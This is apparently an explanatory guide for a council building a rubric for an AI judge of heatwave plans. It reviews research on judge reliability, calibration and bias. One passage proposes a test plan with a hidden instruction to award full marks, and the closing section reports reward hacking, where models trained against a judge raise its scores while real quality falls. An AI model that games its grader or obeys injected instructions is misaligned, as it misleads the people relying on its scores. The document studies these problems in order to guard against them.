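Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on most of the judges. In the heatwave rubric, that would mean changing "Cooled rooms must stay open until 8 p.m. unless another one nearby is open" to "If another cooled room nearby is open, a room may close before 8 p.m. Otherwise it must stay open." The rule is the same, but the exception now comes first. Weng and colleagues did not test which position gives more accurate verdicts, so the council should pick one and use it throughout.

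Rewording changed the verdicts of GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest of the five models, no more often than rerunning it with the same wording did, so the changes are probably noise. Weng and colleagues still rate the model "fragile", mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts came from clear cases with equivalent wording.

Some of the measured effect may also come from small differences in meaning. One sample rewrite replaces "authorization" with "consent". The two words would count as equivalent under the annotators' test, but an employer can authorize the release of a record without the employee's consent.

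Even administrative details such as a version number can change a judge's verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added a review date and an evaluator's ID to the policy, four of the judges each changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of their verdicts. Of the 43 changes, 35 were from safe to unsafe, whereas random noise would change about as many verdicts in each direction. The council should keep such notes out of the prompt.

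A judge's sensitivity to wording also depends on the rubric. Among the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second. *JudgeSense* (2026) proposes measuring each judge once on a fixed set of paraphrased prompts and reusing the result elsewhere, which would save work but miss such differences between rubrics. The council therefore has to test its judge on its own rubric.

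### Fixing the wording before grading starts

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, try to make the original wording matter less. Their method, RULERS, has three steps:

1. **A fixed checklist.** A model turns the rubric into 20 items, grouped by the quality they measure, with rules about the evidence each one needs. A program saves the list with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change, and the judge uses the same list for every text.
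2. **Quoted evidence.** The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and copies supporting sentences from the text. A program checks that the quotations are really there. It then adds up the marks for each quality, divides by the maximum and converts the result to the scale. If five items about public warnings get 2, 2, 1, 0 and 1, the result is 6/10, which becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.
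3. **Adjustment to human scores.** A program uses 200 texts with human scores to learn how to combine the results into one number. It then matches the two distributions. A plan whose number is higher than 70% of those in the sample gets the score that stands 70% of the way up the human scores.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS reached a weighted kappa of 0.708 on 7,421 school essays, compared with 0.458 for a prompt that only asked for a score. About a third of the gain came from the adjustment, since applying it to the simple prompt's scores raised their kappa to 0.541. On news summaries, two Llama judges did better with other methods than with RULERS.

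Hong and colleagues also removed the fixed list, the evidence and the matching of distributions, one at a time. Each removal lowered kappa on all four sets of texts. On the essays, though, the drops were between 0.02 and 0.05, smaller than their standard errors, so it isn't clear how much each feature contributes.

The RULERS paper tested the effect of wording and order by paraphrasing the rubric or reversing its order before the first step. One paraphrase changed "crystal clear and completely logical" to "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning". Agreement with humans stayed fairly steady with RULERS and moved more with methods that gave the judge the raw rubric. The result appears only in a chart, and agreement can stay steady even when many scores change, as the Qwen3-8B figures show. The comparison also favoured RULERS, because it adjusted its scores to fit human scores and the rival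 methods did not. If a paraphrase makes a judge harsher on every essay, refitting that adjustment cancels the change.

The council can copy the first two steps without the third. It should save the final prompt and use that exact text for every plan. This guarantees equal treatment, but if the original rubric is vague, the checklist will probably be vague too, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

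### Changes that alter the meaning

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed criteria while leaving the answers unchanged. An answer that meets a criterion should fail the reversed version, and vice versa. On 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, the checklist benchmark, their judge changed its verdict as expected for only 16.8% of the answers written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

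The judge in both cases was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. It answered "not met" to both versions for 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's. Some of those pairs of verdicts may be correct, because another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversals, and a reversed criterion isn't always a strict negation. For example, the strict negation of "The plan tells residents to close their shutters" is "The plan does not tell residents to close their shutters", and every plan meets exactly one of the two. But a model might instead write "The plan tells residents to open their shutters", and a plan that never mentions shutters would fail both versions. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversals by hand but did not report how many were strict negations.

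A second experiment kept the criterion fixed and changed the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet the criterion and another to violate it. Over 493 pairs, the judge got both right 37.7% of the time, got both wrong 17.8% of the time and gave both the same verdict in the remaining 44.5%. Random guessing would give 25%, 25% and 50%. Either the judge was very weak or many of the answers didn't meet or violate the criterion as intended, and in both cases the council can learn little about a current judge from the result.

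Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdicts using only the text of each criterion, not the answer. On new criteria, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Criteria marked as unmet tended to be longer and contained words such as "not" and "fail" more often.

This result may reflect how hard each criterion is to meet, rather than a judge that decides before reading the answer. A teacher can often predict which exam questions a class will fail without seeing any papers, because some questions are harder. Similarly, "mentions drinking water" is easier to meet than "adjusts the dose for patients with kidney disease", and a classifier can learn the difference from the words. Bagaria and colleagues recognise this possibility and ran the two reversal experiments to address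 it. Training the same classifier on human verdicts would be a more direct check. If it predicted those equally well, the difficulty of the criteria would be enough to explain the result.

Newer judges clearly respond to changes in meaning. Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient version of their safety policy. Under the strict version, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it is unsafe only with clear evidence that the user did not authorize the recipient or that the disclosure does significant harm. When in doubt, the judge should answer "unsafe" under the strict version and lean towards "safe" under the lenient one. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts on 200 records, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes across the five judges, 515 were in the expected direction.

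A milder edit, which mainly changed "must not" to "should avoid", had much less effect. After subtracting noise, the share of verdicts it changed ranged from −2.5% to 6.1%, about the same as for restructuring the sentences. Weng and colleagues conclude that meaningful and meaningless changes affect judges about equally. This fits the milder edit, but the full switch had at least three times the effect of any rewrite that kept the meaning.

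Four of the judges may have reacted too strongly to the full switch. Human annotators gave 150 of the 200 cases the same label under a strict and a lenient standard, but these judges changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on those cases. The annotators' two standards may have been closer together than the two policies, so these changes don't prove that the judges were wrong, but they do show how much a rubric's overall tone can change a pass rate.

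The council should decide how the judge should handle doubtful cases and write this into the rubric. For example, the rubric could say "If the plan does not say who will make the checks, mark this item as not met" instead of "checks should be well organised", which doesn't cover that case. The council should also avoid softening words like "reasonably" and "where possible" unless it wants a more lenient judge.

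### Examples inside the criteria

Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of short examples in the *ResearchRubrics* criteria, which people had written for long research reports. A heatwave criterion in the same style would be "The plan explains how people without internet access will receive warnings (e.g., loudspeaker vans, leaflets, phone calls)." The table compares the original criteria, which had such examples, with two altered versions. It gives macro F1 against human verdicts, with "partially satisfied" counted as "not satisfied".

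| Reports written by | Original criteria, with examples | Examples removed | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's system | 0.724 | 0.696 | 0.508 |
| Google's Gemini system | 0.760 | 0.733 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI's system | 0.721 | 0.709 | 0.528 |

Examples raised agreement by 1.2 to 2.8 points here and by 2.5 to 3.6 points with three verdicts. The gain is small but consistent, and adding examples takes few resources. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because Sharma and colleagues used a model to remove the examples, and its edits may have damaged the criteria in other ways.

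A judge could also treat the examples as a complete list and fail a plan that sends volunteers door to door. Using varied examples and adding "or another method" should reduce that risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

Having a model expand each criterion by rephrasing it and adding qualifiers and examples did far more harm. Agreement fell by 19 to 22 points with two verdicts and by 15 to 19 with three. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis. The human graders had presumably worked from the original text, so if the model turned "mentions side effects" into "discusses common and rare side effects with their frequency", a judge that followed the new text perfectly would disagree with them. The result shows that the rewritten criteria required something different, which is a good reason to avoid them, but not that longer criteria are harder for a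 judge to apply.

RAND's experiments, in which a model rewrote an expert rubric, also produced larger errors. RULERS has a model convert the rubric too, but gives it tighter instructions to stay faithful to the original and not invent a new scoring system. Hong and colleagues repeated the conversion three times for each of four rubrics, and only one item across all twelve lists lacked support in the original. A model can therefore help with drafting, provided that a person compares each new criterion with the old one and checks whether any plan would now get a different verdict.

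### Replacing vague words

Words like "mostly", "adequate" and "realistic" leave the judge to choose a threshold. Human graders often share a threshold without writing it down. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that people who grade essays by learners of English may compare each essay with others by learners, while a judge has only the rubric's wording. They list this as one of several possible reasons judges fall short of human graders on some criteria.

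When Kim and colleagues reversed the scoring scales for news summaries, the scores from six of the seven judges changed least for consistency with the source article and most for coherence or relevance. The researchers suggest that a criterion is more robust when the judge can check it against something outside its own opinion. Their data contain exceptions, such as safety, where scores changed a lot although the criteria were fairly explicit.

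The council can apply the idea by replacing each vague word with something the judge can find or count:

| Before | What the judge has to guess | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covers most of the required points | Whether six out of ten is enough | Contains at least eight of the ten required points |
| Mostly fits the available staff | Whether to count measures or hours | All measures together need no more than 64 staff hours a day |
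| Adequate checks on old people living alone | How many people, and how often | Every resident over 75 who lives alone gets a call or a visit on each hot day |
| A realistic timetable | The deadline and the likely delays | Every measure can be ready by 1 June, using the delivery and training times in the briefing |
| A realistic number of volunteers | Whether people will turn up | Names the group that will provide the volunteers and says how many it provided last summer |

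The council itself has to make the decisions in the new wordings, such as choosing eight points instead of seven and adding delivery and training times to the briefing. Under a fixed limit, 65 staff hours would score very differently from 64, so the feasibility bands allow a small overrun. Volunteer turnout is still a forecast, so the last row requires only evidence that a person can use to judge it.

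Some qualities can't sensibly be defined by a number. For "clear warnings", the council can give one example that meets the criterion, such as "Drink water every hour, and go to the library if your home is above 30°C", and one that doesn't, such as "Take appropriate precautions".

None of these experiments compared a vague word with a precise replacement, so the council should test its new wordings on about ten plans whose staff hours it already knows. The judge grades the plans twice with the final text, once with a paraphrase, and once with the limit cut from 64 hours to 40. The paraphrase should change no more verdicts than grading again with the same text does. The lower limit should change the verdict for plans that need more than 40 hours and at most 64, and for no others.

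## Testing whether the scores are reliable and tell texts apart

The small pilots described so far each test one choice, such as a number range or a paraphrase. Before relying on the finished rubric, the council should run one larger test to check how much the scores change when the judge grades a plan again, whether better plans score higher, and whether a 7 from the judge means the same as a 7 from a person.

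### The test in order

1. **Collect plans of every quality.** The council can reuse the 50 or so plans from its pilot of score ranges and add 30 new ones, which nobody uses until the last step. If most plans are middling, it should edit some to make them much better or worse. It also needs uneven plans, such as a complete plan that the town can't staff.
2. **Have people grade them.** Two people grade every plan with the rubric, without seeing each other's scores or the judge's.
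3. **Repeat the judge.** The judge grades each of the 50 plans five times, with the model, prompt and settings that the council will use later.
4. **Compare.** The council measures the noise between runs, the spread between plans, the average gap between judge and people, and their agreement. It looks at the uneven plans separately.
5. **Revise.** It changes one thing in the rubric at a time and repeats steps 3 and 4. If a change alters what earns a score, and doesn't only make the wording clearer, the two people have to grade again too.
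6. **Retest on the 30 unseen plans.** After several revisions, the rubric will suit the first 50 plans partly by luck. If the council revises it again after this step, it needs new plans for another retest.

The uneven plans matter because a judge model can do well on ordinary texts and still miss a fatal fault. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal exams, describes a Polish test in which the judge model had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave between 85 and 90 points out of 100 to three answers that the examiners had failed for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37.

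Nagl also recommends including a few texts with known outcomes. For the council, these could be an empty document, a copy of the briefing, and a plan with a hidden instruction to award full marks. The first two should score near zero on coverage, and the hidden instruction should not raise the plan's score.

Human grades are also noisy. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. The council should therefore compare the judge's agreement with the two people to their agreement with each other. Even experts disagree with one another about feasibility, so low agreement on that criterion may be weak evidence of a problem with the judge.

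### A worked calculation

Suppose the council tries two rubrics, X and Y, on the same plans, both with scores from 0 to 10. Two variances describe the results. The noise variance, N, is how much the scores for one plan vary between runs. The true-score variance, T, is how much the plans differ in their long-run average scores. The reliability of the mean of k runs is:

reliability = T / (T + N/k)

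| | Rubric X | Rubric Y |
|---|---|---|
| True-score variance, T | 0.25 | 4 |
| Noise variance, N | 0.25 | 1 |
| Reliability of one run | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Reliability of the mean of four runs | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Two runs round to the same whole number | 49% | 27% |
| The better of two random plans scores higher in one run | 75% | 85% |

The last two rows assume that the differences between plans and the noise both follow bell curves. Repeat scores match exactly nearly twice as often under Rubric X, because its noise is smaller. But its scores for different plans are also closer together, with a standard deviation of only half a point, so a little noise can reverse their order. Rubric Y is noisier but still separates the plans better, so a council that chose the rubric with more exact matches would choose the wrong one.

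Rubric X needs four runs to be as reliable as rubric Y is with one, at four times the cost. Rewriting rubric X's bands so that the plans' scores spread out more could make it as reliable with a single run.

To estimate the variances, a program first calculates the variance of each plan's five scores and averages these variances to get N. It then calculates the variance of the plans' average scores and subtracts N/5, because averaging five scores still leaves a fifth of the noise. For rubric X, the averages would have a variance of about 0.30, so T = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

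Zhu's simulations showed that reliability depends on how much the texts differ, so X and Y can be compared fairly only because both graded the same plans. If the council has added extreme plans, it should also calculate the reliability without them, since most of its real decisions will involve plans of similar quality.

The word "true" is also misleading, because T describes differences in the judge's own long-run average. If the judge always gives extra points for confident prose, those points count towards T. High reliability shows only that the judge measures something consistently, so the human scores are needed to check whether it measures the right thing.

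### Why averaging doesn't remove bias

Averaging scores across runs shrinks N because a score that is too high on one run is often too low on another. But if a judge scores every plan a point too low on every run, the average is also a point too low.

Sunkavalli's experiment with 12 judges shows how large this problem can be. It used the 977 Brazilian essays and 1,400 American school essays. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human average on a 1,000-point scale, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below it. The correlations with human scores didn't reveal this 219-point gap in severity.

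Sunkavalli also divided the variation in all the scores by source. Differences between essays and their topics accounted for about 60%, differences in the judges' severity for 17%, and disagreements between judges about particular essays for 14%. Noise between runs made up 8%, and repeated runs of one judge can reduce only that part.

For a single judge, the squared error is roughly the sum of three parts:

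error² = (average gap)² + (disagreement about particular texts)² + N/k

After three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a root-mean-square error of 243 points. If its noise was average for the 12 judges, the noise variance remaining after three runs (N/k) was about 25², so even an unlimited number of runs would reduce the error only to about 242. Removing the average gap of 189 points would reduce the error from 243 to 153.

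Repeatability depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Sunkavalli ran the main experiment at a temperature of 0.7. At 0, one judge gave identical scores every time. Yet no judge's average score changed by more than 9 points between the two settings, so lowering the temperature makes the scores look more reliable without correcting how harshly the judges grade.

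Averaging different judges helps a little more, because their differences in strictness partly cancel out. But 11 of the 12 judges were stricter than the people, and the average of all 12 was still 88 points too low.

Two trained raters had graded each of the American essays, so the judges can be compared with people. The two raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the difference, but when Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'. On three of the four sets of American essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two raters were from each other.

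The judges in this experiment are no longer the newest models, and a limit of 100 tokens per reply stopped them from reasoning before they scored. Newer judges that reason first may differ less, but anyone using a council would have to measure this before relying on it.

### What calibration repairs

The simplest way to correct a judge's severity is to compare its scores with people's on a sample of texts and add the average gap to every score it gives. If people average 6.0 on 30 plans and the judge averages 4.8, every later score goes up by 1.2.

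Sunkavalli tested this and two other methods on Brazilian essays that had played no part in the calibration. One of them, linear equating, also stretches the scores so that their spread matches the human spread. The other matches the whole distribution of scores, as RULERS does. These are the typical errors, averaged over the judges:

| Method | Human-graded essays used | Typical error, in points out of 1,000 |
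|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0 | 191 |
| Add the average gap | 10 | 167 |
| Add the average gap | 30 | 162 |
| Add the average gap | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays gave most of the benefit. Matching the distribution did worse than adding one number, probably because 100 essays are too few to fit a curve. The difference between linear equating and the simple gap was too small to be sure it was real.

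Even the best method left about 150 points of error, because calibration can't fix disagreements about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Adding the average gap to Nova Lite's scores cut this to 10%, but raised the share that failed on human scores and passed on Nova Lite's from 1% to 16%. The two sets of scores therefore still gave different results for about a quarter of the essays. The human scores contain errors too, so the judge isn't responsible for all of these mismatches. A council with a pass mark should still have a person read every plan that scores near it.

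A single number for severity is also not enough if severity changes with quality. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Much of this apparent change in severity may come from error in the human scores. The essays with the highest human scores include some that a generous grader overrated, and any second grader would tend to score those lower.

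Having two human raters avoids this problem. Sunkavalli sorted the American essays by one rater's score and compared the judges with the other rater. All 11 judges still became stricter as quality rose on two of the four sets, but the third set showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the reverse. The council's two graders make the same check possible.

Calibration applies only to the rubric that the judge used. When 11 of the judges gave the Brazilian essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, with some judges becoming harsher and others more lenient. Paraphrasing the rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of severity in Portuguese (a Kendall's tau of 0.89) but not in English (0.56). The council should therefore calibrate after it last revises the rubric.

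The town should also keep calibration separate from rubric design. If a program adjusts the weights of coverage and feasibility until the totals match human scores, it changes what the town rewards. Nagl treats such a change as a grading decision that the examiner has to approve.

### When the model changes

A provider can replace a model while the rubric stays the same. Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of several judges on the Brazilian essays:

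| Change of model | Change in average score | Change in weighted kappa with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.025 to 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.122 to 0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to 0.030 |

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance would explain, and their direction varied, even among one company's models. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its pupils would seem to have lost 133 points even if their writing was no worse. On average, calibrating each version on 100 human-graded essays removed this false decline, give or take about 13 points.

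Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted that severity would shift while agreement stayed the same, so ordinary checks would miss the change. The results refuted this prediction, since agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. But the council can't tell from a fall in kappa whether the new model is stricter or more lenient, or by how much.

A better check is to keep a fixed set of plans and grade them again whenever the model may have changed. In Sunkavalli's simulations, comparing the old and new versions' scores on 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. The council should use a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, though providers also withdraw models. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli halfway through the experiment.

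### Halo

If a judge scores a plan's feasibility higher because it rated the plan's coverage highly, the separate scores contain less information than they seem to. A high correlation between criteria doesn't prove this, because good writers often do well on everything. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and each criterion's difficulty. If what remains of the scores still correlates between criteria, one impression may be affecting several of the judge's scores.

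In the first comparison, the judges looked worse than some trained human raters, but the essays and criteria were different. The judges' average correlation was 0.26 on the Brazilian essays. The human raters' correlations on American essays were between 0.00 and 0.07 for one set and 0.26 for another.

When the judges and raters graded the same American essays on the same criteria, the result reversed. On one set, the judges' median was 0.19 and the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the judges' median was 0.37 and the raters had 0.53 and 0.59. The human figures had risen sharply, although the raters' scores were the same, because the statistical model now included the judges. The measure is too unstable to show whether people or judges have more halo, and Sunkavalli leaves the question open. The same-essay comparison was also added after the first result was known.

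The practical finding is better supported. When six cheap judges scored each criterion in a separate call, their median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16 on the same 125 essays, and five of the six improved. The heatwave rubric already uses separate calls. The council can test for halo directly by changing a plan only to make its visiting scheme impossible, then checking that the coverage score doesn't change.

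### Compressed scores and ties

Rubric X has a low T because it compresses the scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* measured how common this compression is by having 12 judges score 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers, one answer at a time. GPT-4 had preferred one answer in each pair. On a scale of 1 to 10, the preferred answers usually scored above 8, but two of the stronger judges gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

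Compression produces ties. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, the same or lower:

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

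More levels reduced ties for both judges. For Llama, correct choices rose by 11.1 points and wrong ones by 4.3, so the extra levels added information. For InternLM, the increases were 17.4 and 17.8 points, no better than breaking each tie with a coin toss. The council should count correct and wrong choices as well as ties. GPT-4's preferences are not human judgements, so the council's own test should use pairs of plans that both of its graders put in the same order.

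Weighting each score by its probability also breaks ties, usually correctly. Across ten sets of answer pairs, it raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 76% to 80% and that of Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, from 74% to 80%. The comparison broke ties between ordinary scores at random, so about half of those ties already counted as correct. The benefit was larger for long rankings. When each judge rated answers from 22 models to the same request, Llama's rank correlation with a reference ranking by GPT-5 mini rose from 0.30 to 0.45.

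The method had much less effect on the scores' correlation with existing ratings on a 1–5 scale, which was 0.61 with Llama's ordinary scores and 0.60 with its weighted ones. It also failed for some models. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on pairs fell from 74% to 64%, and its correlation with the reference ranking fell from 0.40 to −0.15. The grading model Prometheus didn't follow the prompt that asked for a bare number, so its probabilities were useless. For such models, the paper recommends training a small classifier on their internal activations, which requires access to their weights.

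Averaging probabilities can hide a problem with the score bands without fixing it. If a judge rates every plan "good, with minor weaknesses", the bands need descriptions that distinguish between those plans.

### Separating the prompt from the text

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates how able a student is from how hard each exam question is. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats each text as a student and each version of the judge's prompt as a question. The versions are the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The model then estimates the chance that a text receives at least score k:

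P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the text's hidden quality, βₖ is the quality at which the chance reaches one half, and α is how sharply the prompt separates texts around that point. Suppose a plan has a quality of 1 and the threshold for a 4 (β₄) is 0.5. The plan's chance of getting at least a 4 is 88% if α = 4 but 56% if α = 0.5, so at the lower value the prompt hardly distinguishes this plan from one just below the threshold.

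The paper checks two things before comparing a judge with people. First, the scores should group texts about equally tightly under all four prompts, with a variation below 10%. Second, at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality should come from differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimate, which is the same idea as T/(T + N).

None of the seven judges passed both checks on every criterion. The worst criterion was a yes/no question about whether a reply in a conversation was understandable, where all seven had a reliability between 0.34 and 0.53. Reliability may be low even if the judges understood the question, because there is little variation to measure when nearly every reply is understandable.

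The problems found by the two checks have different fixes. Adding detailed definitions to the prompt often made the scores less sensitive to small edits. GPT-4o's variation on "naturalness" fell from 28% to 10%, and to 1% when it also reasoned before scoring, though some other judges became less stable. Moving from three score levels to five raised reliability on the graded criteria to at least 0.90 for all seven judges, and seven levels brought no consistent further gain. Part of the improvement from three levels to five is automatic, because five levels give the statistical model more information about each text.

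A judge could also pass these checks by repeating the same mistake, because the four prompts were nearly identical and the judges ran at a temperature of 0. To compare the judge with people, the paper plots the judge's hidden quality against the human scores. On summaries, hidden quality rose steadily with the human scores, which suggests that the judge and the people differed mainly in how they used the scale, so calibration may help. On some image tasks, hidden quality levelled off or fell as the human scores rose. Rescaling can't fix that, because the judge seems to be assessing something other than what the people assessed.

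The council doesn't need this statistical model for 50 plans. A plot of the judge's average score at each human score would show the same patterns.

### Altered texts

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides free software that automates many of these tests. A model rewrites sample texts. Some changes should not affect the score, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase, or a longer or shorter version with the same content, while others should, such as a rewrite that clearly breaks the rubric. The software also submits identical copies to the judge, and it can generate a text for every level of a scale. A person can accept, edit or reject each altered text before it goes to the judge.

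That review is worth the time. In one test, a model edited 16 records of AI agents to make them violate the rubric, and people had to correct 14 of them. Without those corrections, the judge could have been marked wrong for accepting a record that still met the rubric.

Four language-model judges from 2024 and 2025 gave the expected yes/no verdict in 60% to 79% of cases on two safety benchmarks, but the expected score in only 37% to 53% of cases on school essays scored from 1 to 6. Exact agreement is harder with six levels than with two, so these figures overstate how much worse the judges did on the essays. On the essays generated for each score level, their average error was less than half a point.

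Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm judges more than paraphrases do, but the essay results don't support this. The judges gave the expected score to 60% of the paraphrased essays and only 37.5% of the identical copies. With the three layout changes, the figures were 35%, 40% and 52.5%, about the same as with no change. Most of these tests used ten texts, so one text changes a single judge's result by ten percentage points. The council should always include unchanged copies and subtract their error rate, as it would when it reverses a scale or rewords a criterion.

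### A rule for admitting a judge

The council then has to decide whether the judge is good enough. For their military planning benchmark, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues admitted a judge only if its kappa with the majority of four experts was at least as high as the experts' average kappa with one another. Its F1 on failed items also had to reach 0.80, so that a judge couldn't qualify by passing nearly everything.

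| Candidate | Kappa with the experts' majority | F1 on failed items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 with softer scoring rules | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The kappa between experts was 0.43, so only GPT-5.6 with the stricter rules met both conditions. This selection rule is useful because it adjusts for the task's difficulty, whereas a fixed threshold such as 0.60 would have excluded every candidate.

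But 0.54 against 0.43 doesn't mean that the judge was better than an expert, because a majority is steadier than any one of its members and the comparison left out the 26 of 190 verdicts on which the experts split two against two. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared the judge with each expert separately, its average kappa was 0.40, slightly below the experts' 0.43. When they compared each expert with the majority of the other three, the experts averaged 0.52 and the judge 0.46. The judge graded about as well as a somewhat below-average member of the panel, which may be good enough for a benchmark.

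They also used the same verdicts to choose between the stricter and softer rules, so the kappa of 0.54 is slightly optimistic. To limit this, they decided in advance to base the choice on half of the items. Kappa was 0.61 on that half and 0.54 overall, so it was probably about 0.47 on the other half. The council should expect the same drop on its unseen plans.

A judge that fails the rule may still be able to rank. Claude Opus 5 graded more leniently than GPT-5.6, but the two ranked ten AI models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.94). However, this ranking is again based on averages over many texts.

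The council can adapt the rule by measuring weighted kappa between its two graders and between the judge and each of them. If, on the 30 unseen plans, the judge's average kappa with the graders is about as high as their kappa with each other, and its average gap is small after calibration, it can grade ordinary plans. It should meet the same standard on the uneven plans, but there are so few of them that a person should read every error.

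### From symptom to rubric fault

If the judge fails the test, the pattern of its errors can help the council decide what to check first. Different faults can produce the same pattern, so the council should run the judge again after each fix to confirm that it worked.

| Symptom | Likely fault to check first |
|---|---|
| The same plan gets different scores on different runs | Vague words such as "adequate", or a plan that falls between two bands |
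| Most plans get a 7 or an 8, with many ties | Neighbouring bands that describe almost the same work, or a high band that is too easy to reach |
| The judge is stricter or more lenient than people by a steady amount | No rule for doubtful cases, or no example of top work; if the wording is sound, calibrate |
| The judge is too generous to weak plans and too strict with strong ones | A bottom band that almost no plan could deserve, or a top band that demands perfection |
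| Agreement is good overall but poor on uneven plans | Mixed bands without a rule for combining the criteria, or a missing cap |
| A fault in one criterion lowers the others | Overlapping criteria, or one call for all of them |
| A paraphrase changes more verdicts than an identical rerun | A criterion that rests on the judge's opinion instead of a fact it can find or count |
| Padding or a bare mention raises the coverage score | Items that don't say what fails |
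| The two people also disagree | Missing limits in the briefing, or a criterion that asks for a forecast |
| Scores agree on the first 50 plans but not on the unseen 30 | Wording or examples that fit the first plans too closely |
| All scores shift although the rubric is the same | A new model version, which calls for a new calibration before any rewriting |

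## What happens when a system is trained against the rubric

Suppose a company wants a model that writes heatwave plans, and it trains one with the council's rubric. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several plans for the same town, and a judge scores them. The training software then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write plans like the high-scoring ones. The score is the reward. A common method, GRPO, compares each plan only with the others in its group:

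advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four plans score 5, 6, 6 and 7, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 5.9, 6, 6 and 6.1 give the same advantages, so a judge's slight bias toward a phrase can affect training as strongly as a real difference in quality. If all four plans get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, so score compression is harmful here too.

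### Why a good ranking is not enough

The rewritten heatwave rubric ranked plans A, B and C sensibly, but it gives the same score as plan C to a plan that says only "This plan takes effect at 32°C." That plan covers one of the ten points, breaks no limit and contradicts nothing, so it scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.4. No town would submit it, so a test on 50 real plans would miss the loophole. A model in training tries many variants, and a weak model may reach 6.4 more easily with a short plan like this than with a real one.

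*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) measured how far scores can drift from quality. Qwen3-8B was trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a second run on science questions, Sonnet's score fell 22 points from its peak. Stricter grading by Sonnet would explain lower scores throughout, but not a fall while GPT-4o-mini's scores rose.

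Both the judge and the rubric can be at fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three stronger models to separate the judge's errors from the rubric's. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria (by weight) early in training and 65% at the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges made three kinds of error about equally often: accepting an answer that met only part of a compound requirement, crediting something the answer only implied, and matching the topic instead of the exact claim.

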